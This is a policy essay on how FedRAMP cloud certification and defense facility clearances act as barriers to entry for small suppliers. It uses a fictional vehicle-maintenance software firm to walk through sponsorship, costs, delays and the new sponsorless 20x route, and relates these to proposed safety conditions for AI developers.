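# FedRAMP authorization and facility clearances as barriers to entry, and what they teach about safety conditions for AI suppliers

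## What FedRAMP and facility clearances are, and when a requirement becomes an entry barrier

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for the US government. Cloud services are software and computing power that customers use over the internet. FedRAMP assesses each service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may access classified information. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work and generally needs FedRAMP approval to sell cloud software to federal agencies.

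For years, a newcomer needed a government body or an established contractor to sponsor it before it could obtain FedRAMP authorization or a facility clearance. In August 2026, FedRAMP opened a route without a sponsor, but facility clearances still require one.

The history matters for AI policy because some proposals would reward AI developers who accept safety conditions, requirements for how they test and secure their systems. The reward might be an advantage in government contracting, or classified cooperation, in which the government shares secret threat information, test results or facilities with a company. Developers would have to prove that they meet the conditions, which takes money and specialist staff. A small developer could be as careful as a large one and still lose the reward because it can't afford the proof.

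Larkfield Software, a fictional company, shows how the approvals differ. It has 20 employees and one product, a cloud service that predicts when vehicles will need repair. It hopes to sell first to a civilian agency with a large truck fleet, and later to an Air Force program that would give the software classified data about aircraft.

### One cloud assessment for many agencies

Larkfield's service would fall within FedRAMP because it would store information on behalf of the civilian agency. Shalanda Young (2024) defined the program's scope in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for the program. The program covers services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information for an agency, but not search engines, social media platforms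 or minor services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk.

FedRAMP dates from December 2011. Steven VanRoekel, then the Federal Chief Information Officer, wanted to end duplicate and inconsistent agency approvals of cloud services. His *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (2011) set up common security requirements, independent assessors to check services against them, and a shared store of the resulting evidence for agencies across the government. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, describes the idea as "do once, use many times", according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

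Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The statute covers cloud services that process unclassified information, and it expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. Its most important provision for a seller, in the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, requires an agency to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for its own use, although the head of the agency can still find a "demonstrable need" for more security.

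Even with that presumption, each agency must itself decide to accept the risk of running a system before using it. This decision is the authorization to operate. If Larkfield wins over the truck agency and then a second agency, the second can reuse the FedRAMP assessment, but its officials must still sign their own authorization. FedRAMP's approval also does not guarantee sales, and Young wrote that it is not an endorsement of a product.

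Until 2026 FedRAMP called its approval an "authorization", which led many people inside and outside government to mistake it for an acceptance of risk on behalf of every agency. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives that confusion as the reason for the new name, FedRAMP Certification. The program also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, which roughly match them, and added an entry level, Class A.

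For now, a provider can get certified by two routes. The older one, Rev5, is named after Revision 5 of the federal catalogue of security controls and normally requires an agency sponsor. The newer one, 20x, lets a provider apply directly to FedRAMP and show measurable security results. Young's 2024 memorandum had already made provision for services that lacked a sponsor but that several agencies could be expected to use. According to the calendar in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), 20x applications opened on August 3 for Class A and on August 31 for Classes B and C. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications from June 11, 2027.

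Agencies have not always followed the requirement. GAO found that the 24 largest agencies increased their use of FedRAMP authorizations by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023, but nine agencies reported using cloud services that lacked authorization. A company in Larkfield's position may therefore face a competitor that sells without authorization, though it would be unwise to build a business on doing so.

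### Clearing a company and clearing a person

FedRAMP Certification does not help Larkfield's Air Force plan, because it covers only unclassified information. A separate program, the National Industrial Security Program, covers classified information held by contractors. President George H. W. Bush created it in January 1993 to replace agencies' separate programs. His order, National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), has two competing aims. Contractors must protect classified information to the same standard as the executive branch, and the program must promote the country's economic and technological interests, which "redundant, overlapping, or unnecessary requirements" would impede.

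The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles facility clearances for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

Despite its name, a facility clearance is a decision about a company and its business structure rather than a building. The preferred term in the regulations is "entity eligibility determination". DCSA looks at where the company is organized and located, its record of lawful conduct, the people who control it, and any foreign ownership, control or influence. Certain senior officials must hold clearances of their own. The company must also need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose, so wanting to enter the defense market is not enough.

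Larkfield cannot start this process itself, because a company "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination" under *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified material.

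A personnel clearance is the matching decision about an individual, and neither clearance substitutes for the other. Suppose Larkfield hires an engineer who held a Top Secret clearance in her last job. She cannot work with classified information for Larkfield until the company has its own clearance, and getting that clearance would not clear its other engineers. DCSA's *FAQs* explain that individuals cannot apply for themselves, and that a cleared employer must first decide that the job requires access. Even then, a cleared person may see only the information they need to know for the job.

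A facility clearance lets a company access classified information but does not by itself allow the company to store it. To store secret documents at its own office, Larkfield would need DCSA to approve its safeguards separately. Without that approval, its engineers could still do classified work at a government site or another contractor's premises.

### The four components of an entry barrier

Economists have argued for decades over what counts as a barrier to entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, observed after a 2005 roundtable of competition authorities that the question had never been universally resolved. George Stigler narrowly defined a barrier as a cost that newcomers must bear but established firms do not, or never had to. An approval that every seller has had to obtain is not a barrier under his definition, however expensive it is. Joe Bain asked instead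 whether established firms can keep their prices above cost for a long time without drawing in competitors.

Bain's question suits government approvals better. Richard Schmalensee's *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (2004) prefers it for antitrust policy, where the goal is to protect consumers. The paper concludes that economies of scale may create a barrier when they involve sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Much of the spending on an approval fits that description. Larkfield cannot resell its assessment report, and the report's cost per sale falls as Larkfield sells more. Some of the money may buy lasting improvements that private customers also value, and that part is better seen as investment in the product.

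For a company deciding whether to seek approval, the barrier has four components:

- **Fixed cost:** what the company must spend regardless of how much it later sells.
- **Delay:** the time before it may begin the work, while salaries and rent continue.
- **Dependence on a sponsor:** the need for someone else to act before an application can go ahead.
- **Uncertainty of success:** the chance that the company spends the money and wins no approval, or wins approval and no contract.

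Three of these fit into a simple calculation. Let *F* be the fixed cost, *R* the expected federal sales per year, *m* the profit margin before the cost of approval, *T* the number of years the opportunity lasts, *d* the years of delay and *p* the chance of success. Seeking approval pays only if

*p* × *m* × *R* × (*T* − *d*) > *F*.

Suppose an approval costs $600,000, and Larkfield expects $1 million a year in federal sales for three years at a margin of 25 percent. If approval were certain and immediate, Larkfield would earn $750,000 before paying for it, enough to justify applying. A one-year delay cuts that to $500,000, and a 60 percent chance of success reduces the expected profit to $300,000, half the cost of the approval. A large vendor with $100 million a year in sales and the same cost, margin, delay and odds would expect $30 million, so it has a reason to apply and Larkfield does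 not, even though both face the same requirement.

A large vendor's service is often more complicated and costs more to assess, so *F* is not actually the same for every vendor. The argument still holds if the cost grows more slowly than sales. Good cost figures are scarce. The agencies and providers that GAO questioned gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because they counted costs in different ways. In the 2022 statute, Congress directed GAO to examine small sellers' "unique costs and potential burdens" and directed an advisory committee to look for ways to get more of their services approved.

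The sponsor fits the formula less neatly, because a company cannot simply buy one. If the rules require a sponsor and none comes forward, *p* is zero however much the company spends. Sponsorship can also worsen the other components. Providers told GAO that agency sponsors were hard to find, while agencies complained that the providers they sponsored were not fully prepared. A sensible newcomer would therefore spend money on preparation before it had a sponsor, and would lose that money if no agency ever agreed to sponsor it.

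The sponsor for a clearance may be a cleared contractor that competes with the newcomer for other work. A company also cannot get a clearance in advance and wait for a contract that needs it. An agency may award a contract before the clearance is granted, but the classified part of the work cannot begin until then. If the decision comes too late for that contract, the agency may ask DCSA to finish the process so that the company can compete for future work. But if no classified contract follows, the rules in the eCFR require DCSA to end the company's eligibility. An established contractor with steady classified work keeps its clearance and can sponsor others.

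FedRAMP also removes a barrier. Without it, Larkfield might face a full assessment at every agency it approached. A company with ten agency customers saves a great deal by paying for one assessment instead of ten, but a company with only one gains nothing from reuse and may pay more than it would have paid to satisfy that agency alone. The program can therefore lower costs for the market as a whole while raising them for the smallest entrants.

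### When a barrier is worth having

A requirement may be meant to keep some firms out. A company that leaves agency data exposed, or that a foreign government controls, can do damage far beyond the value of its contract, and others will bear most of that damage. The classification levels reflect how much damage a release could cause. Under the eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, the release of Secret information could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and the release of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage".

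GAO reported that in 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents that likely involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology from industry. Clearing a company does not make it safe, since DCSA documented 815 security violations among already cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Neither figure measures how many losses the clearance rules prevented, which any justification for the rules has to show.

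Bush's 1993 order sets a reasonable test by requiring officials who write the program's detailed rules to weigh the damage a disclosure could cause, the threat of disclosure, and the short- and long-term costs of the safeguards. The same test can apply to each component of a barrier separately, because a rule may be worth its fixed cost and still impose a delay that protects nobody. The test should count only the benefit a rule adds over a cheaper alternative, since almost any security requirement looks good compared with having none.

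Both programs already adjust some of their requirements to the risk involved. FedRAMP's Class A offers a lower starting point, but FedRAMP (2026) advises agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. Facility clearances also come in levels, but a company must find a sponsor whether it needs access to Confidential information, the lowest level, or Top Secret information.

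Requiring a sponsor for a facility clearance rations the government's investigative effort more clearly than it protects secrets. It ties each clearance to an actual need, which limits how many companies are eligible to receive secrets, but even a cleared company receives none until an agency or contractor has a reason to share them. This security argument doesn't apply to FedRAMP, because assessing another cloud service gives nobody access to federal data. Requiring a sponsor there mainly saved reviewers' time.

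## Getting a cloud service approved with an agency sponsor

The Rev5 route, in which an agency sponsors the newcomer, is closing, but nearly all the evidence on what FedRAMP costs and how long it takes comes from companies that used this route. FedRAMP tells agencies that are still partway through a sponsorship to keep following the old instructions, which it now files as legacy material.

### Choosing a level and drawing the boundary

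The provider first works out how much harm a failure of its service could do. At the low level, a leak, corruption or loss of the data would have limited effects on an agency or individuals. At the moderate level the effects would be serious, and at the high level severe or catastrophic. Larkfield's maintenance records would probably count as moderate, roughly Class C today. Most of the demand is also for moderate services. GAO found that they made up about 76 percent of the authorizations that the 24 largest agencies were using in April 2023, and high services another 17 percent.

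Choosing a level costs a provider almost nothing, but the choice determines how much it spends on every later step. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) lists roughly 300 safeguards that a provider must address, from login rules to fire protection. A provider that chooses too low a level and later wants a higher one has to apply for a new certification.

Next the provider draws the system boundary, which determines what the assessor will test. Larkfield might run its software on a larger company's cloud, send alerts through an email service and track errors with another tool. If agency data passes through all three, each is relevant to the assessment. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that its boundary guidance had been confusing for years, and it has since written a simpler standard that covers only the components that can directly affect customers' information.

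The provider pays for any rebuilding, and small companies often don't realize how much work is involved until this stage. Eight of the providers in GAO's study, three of them small businesses, said that changing their services to meet the requirements was costly and slow. Many had designed their products for commercial customers and had to replace their encryption or re-engineer the underlying infrastructure. Four had to run some functions twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government. According to FedRAMP, nearly every service authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version, and these tended to be worse and more expensive than the commercial versions.

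### Finding a sponsor

The provider now needs an agency that will issue the first authorization to operate. It may already have a contract with one. Under FedRAMP's legacy guide, the provider should start with a working system, committed executives and a team of at least a technical writer, a technical expert and a project manager. If Larkfield used its own staff, that team would make up 15 percent of its workforce.

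A case can stall here even when the agency wants the product, because the fleet manager who would use Larkfield's software cannot sponsor it. The agency's authorizing official, who accepts security risk on its behalf, must ask FedRAMP to list the service as in process, and may never have heard of Larkfield. Once the official agrees, the agency, the provider and FedRAMP hold a kickoff meeting to go over the boundary, the known security gaps and the schedule.

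Providers could once reassure a hesitant agency by paying an independent assessor for a smaller preliminary review, which earned them the label "FedRAMP Ready". FedRAMP stopped accepting submissions for the label on July 28, 2026. It still accepts recent readiness reports as support for a Class A application (FedRAMP, 2026).

Providers could once seek authorization without an agency sponsor by applying to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. Each provider submitted a business case, and the board chose which services to take on, partly by how many agencies already used them. A chosen provider then had to pass a readiness assessment and a full assessment before the board reviewed its package in depth and issued a provisional authorization.

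The board never handled many cases. GAO counted 217 services that received or renewed an authorization between 2020 and 2022, of which 191 had come through an agency and 26 through the board. Congress provided for a replacement body in its December 2022 statute, and Young's 2024 memorandum abolished the old structure. By October 2024 the board had been shut for nearly a year, and some providers had spent money on applications that nobody would finish. Representative Nancy Mace complained at the time that the government had closed one route before opening another.

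### Writing the package and paying the assessor

Once it has a sponsor, the provider writes a system security plan, which describes the service and explains how it meets each requirement. The cost is mostly staff time or consultants' fees. Two providers told GAO that the documents were difficult to create and keep current, and one had to write a new set because FedRAMP required its own templates. FedRAMP has since withdrawn the templates and now expects structured data that software can read. This should eventually save work, but providers partway through the old process have to learn the new format.

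Four of the six agencies that GAO questioned said that providers arrived with incomplete documents, a poor understanding of the process or no firm commitment from their own management. Officials at one Treasury bureau said they often had to guide providers through the process.

The provider also hires the independent assessor, who writes a test plan with the agency's input, tests the system and reports every weakness found, along with a recommendation. The provider must not change the service during testing, so a company that normally releases software every week has to pause its releases. The provider then writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses and presents it to the agency.

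Assessors can also add delay and expense. Providers complained to GAO that assessors read the same requirement differently, and one said a strict reading could raise its costs significantly. Members of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (FSCAC), which Congress created to advise on the program, disagreed about whether there were enough assessors. In notes attached to a draft of FSCAC's *2024 FedRAMP Recommendations to the GSA Administrator*, one member blamed a shortage and another blamed "phantom requirements" that became known only at the end.

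A slow sponsor can now make the assessment more expensive. The 2026 rules, which bind every new applicant from January 1, 2027, require a Class C assessment to be no more than three months old when the provider applies to FedRAMP. If the agency takes longer than that to decide, the assessor must check what has changed, and after nine months the provider needs a new assessment. The provider must pay for this extra work even if the agency caused the entire delay.

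### From the agency's signature to monthly monitoring

The agency reviews the package and may ask for more testing. If it accepts the remaining risk, its authorizing official signs the authorization to operate. The agency uses its own staff and contractors for this review, which competes with the security office's other work. One provider told GAO that agencies had no formal process for these reviews. Another said that authorizing officials changed jobs so often that it kept having to explain its service to new ones.

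FedRAMP's own review comes after the signature and is much lighter; FedRAMP calls it "cursory". Reviewers check that the package is complete and lists the known weaknesses consistently, and they may send questions back to the provider. FedRAMP pays for the review from its own budget. The review used to be heavier, but FedRAMP announced in March 2025 that it would stop what it called "triple check" reviews, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Announces New Approach to Assessing Security of Cloud Services Providers*.

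After certification, a provider under the legacy procedure sends its agency customers security scans and an updated list of unfixed weaknesses every month, and pays for an independent assessment every year. Each agency reviews the material for its own purposes. Providers also needed approval for significant changes to their products. Approval took 4 to 12 months, according to the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that FedRAMP quoted in its account of the program's failings. FedRAMP has been replacing the approval requirement with a duty to notify customers.

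If the only agency customer leaves, the service can stay certified while the provider looks for another. The service's public listing then carries a warning that neither FedRAMP nor any agency is monitoring the service, which probably makes a new customer harder to find.

### Why agencies hesitate to sponsor

Under FedRAMP's current guidance, a sponsor accepts the risk of a service only for its own use, in its own system, and doesn't have to monitor the service for other agencies. An official who held the common but mistaken belief that the sponsor accepts the risk for the whole government would have good reason to refuse. I doubt that correcting the mistake would produce many more sponsors, though, because the reluctance that providers described to GAO was about money.

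The sponsor pays for a review that other agencies then reuse. Suppose the truck agency expects Larkfield's software to save it $200,000, and sponsoring it would cost $380,000. Four other agencies could each gain $100,000 from the software after paying for their own, smaller reviews. The government as a whole would gain $600,000 for $380,000 of work, but the truck agency would lose $180,000, so it declines. Each of the other four would also do better to wait for another agency to sponsor the software.

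Reuse on this scale is realistic. In April 2023 there were 300 authorized services, and the 24 largest agencies had used FedRAMP authorizations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. Providers told GAO that agencies wanted their products but did not want to hire the staff or contractors that sponsorship required. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

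The example somewhat overstates the burden of sponsoring, since an agency that wants a service must authorize it anyway. Sponsoring adds only the extra work of being the first agency to do so. FedRAMP tells agencies that the amount of extra work depends on the quality of the package, which gives them a reason to prefer experienced providers over companies like Larkfield.

FedRAMP had a financial reason to leave authorization work with agencies. Its January 2026 proposal, *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)*, estimated that an initial authorization under the old rules might cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars. Doing them all centrally would have cost considerably more than FedRAMP's peak budget of $25 million, and its budget had since fallen to $10 million. A later draft of recommendations by the advisory committee, FSCAC, suggested charging providers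 an upfront fee instead. Newcomers would then not have depended on a sponsor, but they would have faced a higher fixed cost.

### What approval cost in GAO's study

The best official cost figures come from a study GAO published in January 2024. GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers, including three small businesses. It picked eight of the providers at random from services authorized between 2020 and 2022, and chose the other five because agencies used their services most. GAO warned that the results could not be generalized, and it did not independently verify the costs.

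Eight providers, including all three small businesses, estimated their costs. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. The average was about $1.55 million, but it means little because the providers counted different things. All eight included the assessor's fees, but four left out their own labor and contractors. Only three, two of them small businesses, included the cost of upgrading their infrastructure.

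One provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only its assessor. A small business put its cost at $3 million, including labor, contractors, the assessor and infrastructure. The second figure is more than eight times the first, but the two don't cover the same work. The assessor's bill can be a small part of the total.

The agencies' estimates are also hard to compare. Five agencies estimated that 59 sponsorships cost between $12,000 and $706,000 each, while the Labor Department had not tracked its costs.

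| Agency | Sponsorships costed | Estimate for each | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 | Separate hours and pay rates for each service; included authorizing its own systems and annual assessments |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | $69,000 on average | Average hours and pay rates |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average | Estimated staff and contractor time |
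| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average | Average hours and pay rates |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 | Project and budget records; included authorizing its own systems |
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average | Average hours and pay rates; some costs left out |

The estimates don't show whether Treasury's figures are higher because its reviews were more thorough, because the services were more complicated, or because it counted more.

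GAO chose only providers whose services were already authorized, so its sample excluded companies that ran out of money or never found a sponsor. Four of the providers still said that finding a sponsor was difficult, and two of those four were small businesses. The study is good evidence that companies had trouble finding sponsors, but it does not measure how many gave up.

Better cost figures are not expected. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed making providers report what their assessments cost, but it dropped the idea a month later after reading the public comments, according to its list of notices.

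### The backlog and the time to approval

After a provider found a sponsor and the sponsor signed off, the service still had to wait for FedRAMP's final decision. In October 2024, at the start of fiscal year 2025, nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that fiscal year. FedRAMP later acknowledged that final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two.

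FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and narrowed the review to checking that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, rather than trying to remove every risk itself. The program completed 131 Rev5 authorizations that year, compared with about 350 in the previous 13 years, and cut the final review to under 30 days. By January 2026, fewer than ten services were in the queue at any one time.

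The best official figure for the whole process comes from FedRAMP, which said that in late 2024 a new provider could expect it to take two to three years, even with a sponsor. This was an expectation, not a measured average. The advisory committee's notes roughly agree. One member asked why it took 18 months to reach an agency's authorization, and another put the FedRAMP queue after that at 30 weeks, for a total of about two years.

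Clearing the queue shortened only the last stage. If the 18-month figure is about right, a provider starting today would still spend most of that time with its assessor and sponsor. Clearing the queue also made the shortage of sponsors easier to see. In the January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP said it could handle more Rev5 cases than agencies were sending.

### Lost sponsors and the last applications

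Some providers lost their sponsors in 2025 when agencies cut contracts and security budgets. A provider in this position might have already rebuilt its product and paid for a full assessment, but it no longer had a sponsor to sign the authorization.

On August 10, 2026, FedRAMP opened two temporary ways for such companies to apply without a sponsor. Under FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*, the Lost Sponsor option is for providers that, between January 2025 and March 2026, either lost a sponsor while FedRAMP listed them as in process or completed a full assessment under an informal agreement with an agency. The Ready Conversion option is for those that completed a readiness assessment or earned the FedRAMP Ready label in the same period. Both options cover only Classes B and C, and applicants still need a full independent assessment.

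FedRAMP estimated in its proposal that it might complete 40 to 50 sponsorless Rev5 cases in 2026. That was a guess about its own capacity, so it is weak evidence of how many providers had lost sponsors. The remedy excludes any company that looked for a sponsor throughout the period without finding one and had not paid for a readiness assessment.

Applications for sponsored certification end on June 11, 2027. According to FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027*, the provider must by then have submitted a complete package with an active agency authorization, and FedRAMP must already be reviewing it, so an agency's signature alone will not be enough. A company that began looking for a sponsor in December 2026 would have about six months to complete a process that recently took 18 months.

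FedRAMP therefore advises agencies to finish sponsorships that are well advanced and, in most cases, to send new providers to the direct route. Providers seeking Class D certification still need a sponsor, though FedRAMP plans to open a direct route for it in 2027. Until then, it suggests that providers at an early stage seek Class C directly and move up later.

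## Getting a cloud service certified without a sponsor

On the 20x route, Larkfield could get certified before any agency agreed to buy its software. It would also have to keep measuring its security and hand over the results, rather than describe its security in writing as the older route required.

### From the 2022 statute to open applications

FedRAMP's authority to run this route comes from the December 2022 statute and OMB's 2024 memorandum. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, explained in a published letter (FedRAMP, 2025) that together they let FedRAMP set the process agencies must follow to assess, authorize and monitor cloud services. In the OMB memorandum, Young also gave a commercial reason for change. FedRAMP began as a way to approve rented computing infrastructure, but agencies now need many more finished applications, such as Larkfield's.

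FedRAMP plans to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least December 31, 2028, a year after its statute is due to expire. It therefore assumes that Congress will renew the law or that the program can run on OMB's authority alone, as it did before 2022.

The General Services Administration announced 20x in March 2025, and FedRAMP tested it first on low-level services. Providers submitted 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, more than FedRAMP had expected. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of them during that phase, partly because a government shutdown kept it from meeting providers for six weeks. The second pilot covered moderate services, and this time FedRAMP chose participants by their proposals. In June 2026 it issued the Consolidated Rules for 2026, one rulebook for both routes, and began taking 20x applications that August.

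### Getting listed and choosing a class

Larkfield's first step is a listing in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalogue of cloud services. Since July 6, 2026, providers have been able to join before they are certified. The listing must describe how agencies might use the service and show that the provider is making progress. FedRAMP received nearly 30 listing forms in the first month.

Larkfield then chooses a class. The table sets out the main differences under the 20x rules.

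| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D (not yet open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical agency use | Most non-sensitive uses | Most low-level uses | Most low- and moderate-level uses | Most unclassified uses |
| Outside assessment before applying | Recent commercial audit or equivalent; FedRAMP assessor optional | FedRAMP assessor required | FedRAMP assessor required | FedRAMP assessor required |
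| Automated checks per indicator | Optional | At least one recommended | At least two required | At least four required |
| Record of past results | Optional | Summaries | Daily data, with at least six months of history | At least 18 months of history |

FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* advises most newcomers to start with Class A, and to avoid going straight to Class C unless they already have an agency contract that requires it. This is awkward for Larkfield, because its maintenance records probably require Class C. It could start with Class A, persuade the truck agency to try the software on less sensitive data, and move to a higher class once the agency wanted more.

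A company usually qualifies for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report less than a year old. The report comes from an outside commercial audit of whether the company's security controls worked over a period of months. If Larkfield already has one because its private customers asked for it, Class A adds fairly little work. If it doesn't, it will usually have to pay for the audit, though it can also show the report to private customers.

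Larkfield must also address seven of FedRAMP's key security indicators, which include logging changes and managing accounts automatically. FedRAMP warns applicants that pointing reviewers to the SOC 2 report isn't enough. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class.

### One indicator, step by step

A key security indicator is a short statement of a result that the provider must achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists more than 40 of them in ten areas, including recovery planning and supply chain risk. A single indicator can cover many safeguards, so the list is not necessarily much lighter than the roughly 300 safeguards for Class C on the older route. For example, FedRAMP links the indicator on network traffic to 13 entries in the federal catalogue of security controls, eight of which it added in October 2026.

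The network indicator requires a provider to keep checking that its machines limit incoming and outgoing traffic. Suppose Larkfield keeps agency records in a database that should accept connections only from Larkfield's application.

On the older route, Larkfield would write a passage in its system security plan explaining which firewall protects the database, who may change the firewall's rules and how often someone reviews them. An assessor would read it, look at the settings or a screenshot of them, and record whether they matched the passage. Teuscher, a security engineer who led several products' submissions in the first 20x pilot, says in *Automating the RMF* (2025) that these plans usually run to 800 to 1,000 pages or more.

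For 20x Class C, Larkfield would need at least two automated checks on the same firewall. One could compare the live settings with the approved settings every hour. The other could try to reach the database from the public internet and record whether the attempt failed. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall to explain why a provider must show both that the blocking rules are in place and that they stop traffic.

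Larkfield would then write a short summary of what the checks measure, how often they run and why they are sufficient. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires this summary and the daily results in place of the old plan. The assessor must examine the checks at a technical level, reading the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone.

Suppose an engineer opens the database to the internet while fixing a fault and forgets to close it. The hourly check would detect the mistake that day, but the written description on file would remain wrong until a monthly scan or the annual assessment revealed the error.

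Automated checks can miss problems because the provider designs them. If Larkfield tests one database and overlooks a second that is unsecured, its results will look perfect, and only an alert assessor will notice the gap. Some indicators also need human judgment, such as one that requires the provider to show that its executives support its security goals.

The two routes are becoming more similar. From January 2027, new Rev5 applicants must also keep a Security Decision Record and summarize how they check that each safeguard works.

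### Assessment, decision and reporting

A Class B or C applicant hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. The three-month limit on the assessment's age applies here too, but no agency can delay the application, so Larkfield can apply as soon as the assessor finishes. It must apply in its own name and must have confirmed within the previous seven days that the package describes the service as it currently runs.

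FedRAMP then reviews the package and decides. Class C normally requires six months of results, but FedRAMP will still consider a new service without them if the provider has the measuring tools in place and agrees to build up the record. FedRAMP can also assess services itself if it has chosen to prioritize them. It calls this "extremely rare", and planned to do it for three AI services in January 2026.

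Certification brings continuing work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), lists quarterly reports, notices of significant changes and a deadline of as little as 15 minutes for reporting some security incidents. Class C providers also need an independent assessment every year. To meet a 15-minute deadline, Larkfield would probably need someone on call day and night, which is much harder for a company with 20 employees than for one with 2,000.

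FedRAMP also tests whether providers answer its messages. After a test in July 2026, it told providers that had not replied to submit a plan for fixing the problem by August 4 or lose their certification the next day (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Rescuing applications that had lost a sponsor

In January 2026, FedRAMP published a proposal, RFC-0023, for companies that had already paid for a Rev5 assessment and had good reason to resist starting again with different evidence. The proposal led to two temporary options, Lost Sponsor and Ready Conversion. It set a deadline of December 16, 2026, but the final version keeps both options open until Rev5 applications end on June 11, 2027.

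Under the final terms, an eligible company can submit refreshed versions of its old documents if it agrees to meet the updated rules by February 19, 2027. Companies that apply from January 1 must meet those rules immediately. FedRAMP will not directly certify the same service under both Rev5 and 20x, so the company must choose one.

FedRAMP left high-level services out of the proposal to save effort. It reasoned that it could do more good by certifying three to five less demanding services than by certifying one high-level service.

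### Companies that run their own servers

According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type*, the 20x route is meant for cloud services that run on infrastructure or platforms that FedRAMP has already certified. A service that runs its own infrastructure can currently use only Rev5, which typically requires a sponsor.

Larkfield qualifies because it rents its computing from a large certified host. The host's tools can also carry out many of the checks Larkfield needs for its evidence. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, matches its products to individual indicators. One product detects settings that no longer match the approved configuration, and another finds permissions that nobody uses.

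A rival with identical software on servers in its own building is much worse off. Unless it qualifies for one of the temporary options, it must find a sponsor, obtain that agency's authorization and apply before FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. After that, the current rules give it no route to certification. It could move to a certified host, but would then have to pay for the move and the rent.

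In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP expected to reserve new Rev5 certifications for companies with their own servers and for high-level services by the end of 2027. The final rules instead close Rev5 to everybody in June. FedRAMP could still extend 20x to companies with their own servers, but the Class D pilot it proposed in October 2026 is for cloud-hosted services.

The restriction makes some sense for security, since a certified host has already passed a review of its buildings and hardware, and FedRAMP's indicators can concentrate on the software. It is hardest on a company that wants to become a host. That company would compete with large cloud businesses that are already certified, and it cannot run on their infrastructure because it wants to sell its own. So 20x lowers the barrier for software sellers while strengthening the position of the hosts they rent from.

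### Results by November 2026

The most recent full count is in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). By November 3, 2026, FedRAMP had granted seven Class A certifications, no full Class B certifications, and one full Class C certification, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. Another 12 services held pilot certifications at Class B, and about 14 held them at Class C. Nearly 100 products had begun the process.

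Perplexity received its certification about nine weeks after Class C applications opened, so FedRAMP can evidently decide quickly. The nine weeks exclude any time the company spent preparing beforehand.

Eight full certifications are too few to show that 20x has opened the market. FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations of all kinds in fiscal year 2025 and hopes eventually to certify thousands of services. The 100 or so products in process show interest, but some may never reach an application. If most do, FedRAMP's staff could fall behind, as they did in the first pilot. FedRAMP answers that a final 20x review costs the government a "tiny fraction" of what a Rev5 authorization did.

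There is little evidence on the cost to providers. Teuscher's submission took one or two full-time engineers, which would be 5 to 10 percent of Larkfield's workforce. But the submission could draw on earlier audits and AI tools, the pilot covered only low-level services, and Teuscher did not report the assessor's fee.

A shorter wait could be worth as much to Larkfield as a lower bill. With the sales and margin assumed earlier, a two-year delay would leave $250,000 of profit to cover the cost of approval, while a six-month delay would leave $625,000. The six months is an assumption, because no one has yet measured how long the whole 20x process takes.

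The evidence on company size is anecdotal. Google and OpenAI hold pilot certifications, and Cisco is among the companies in process. FedRAMP has also praised Meridian, which took its learning management system through the first pilot, for moving quickly with a fairly small compliance engineering team and a simple product. That is encouraging for a company like Larkfield, but it is one case that FedRAMP chose to highlight.

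### The agency's decision still comes afterwards

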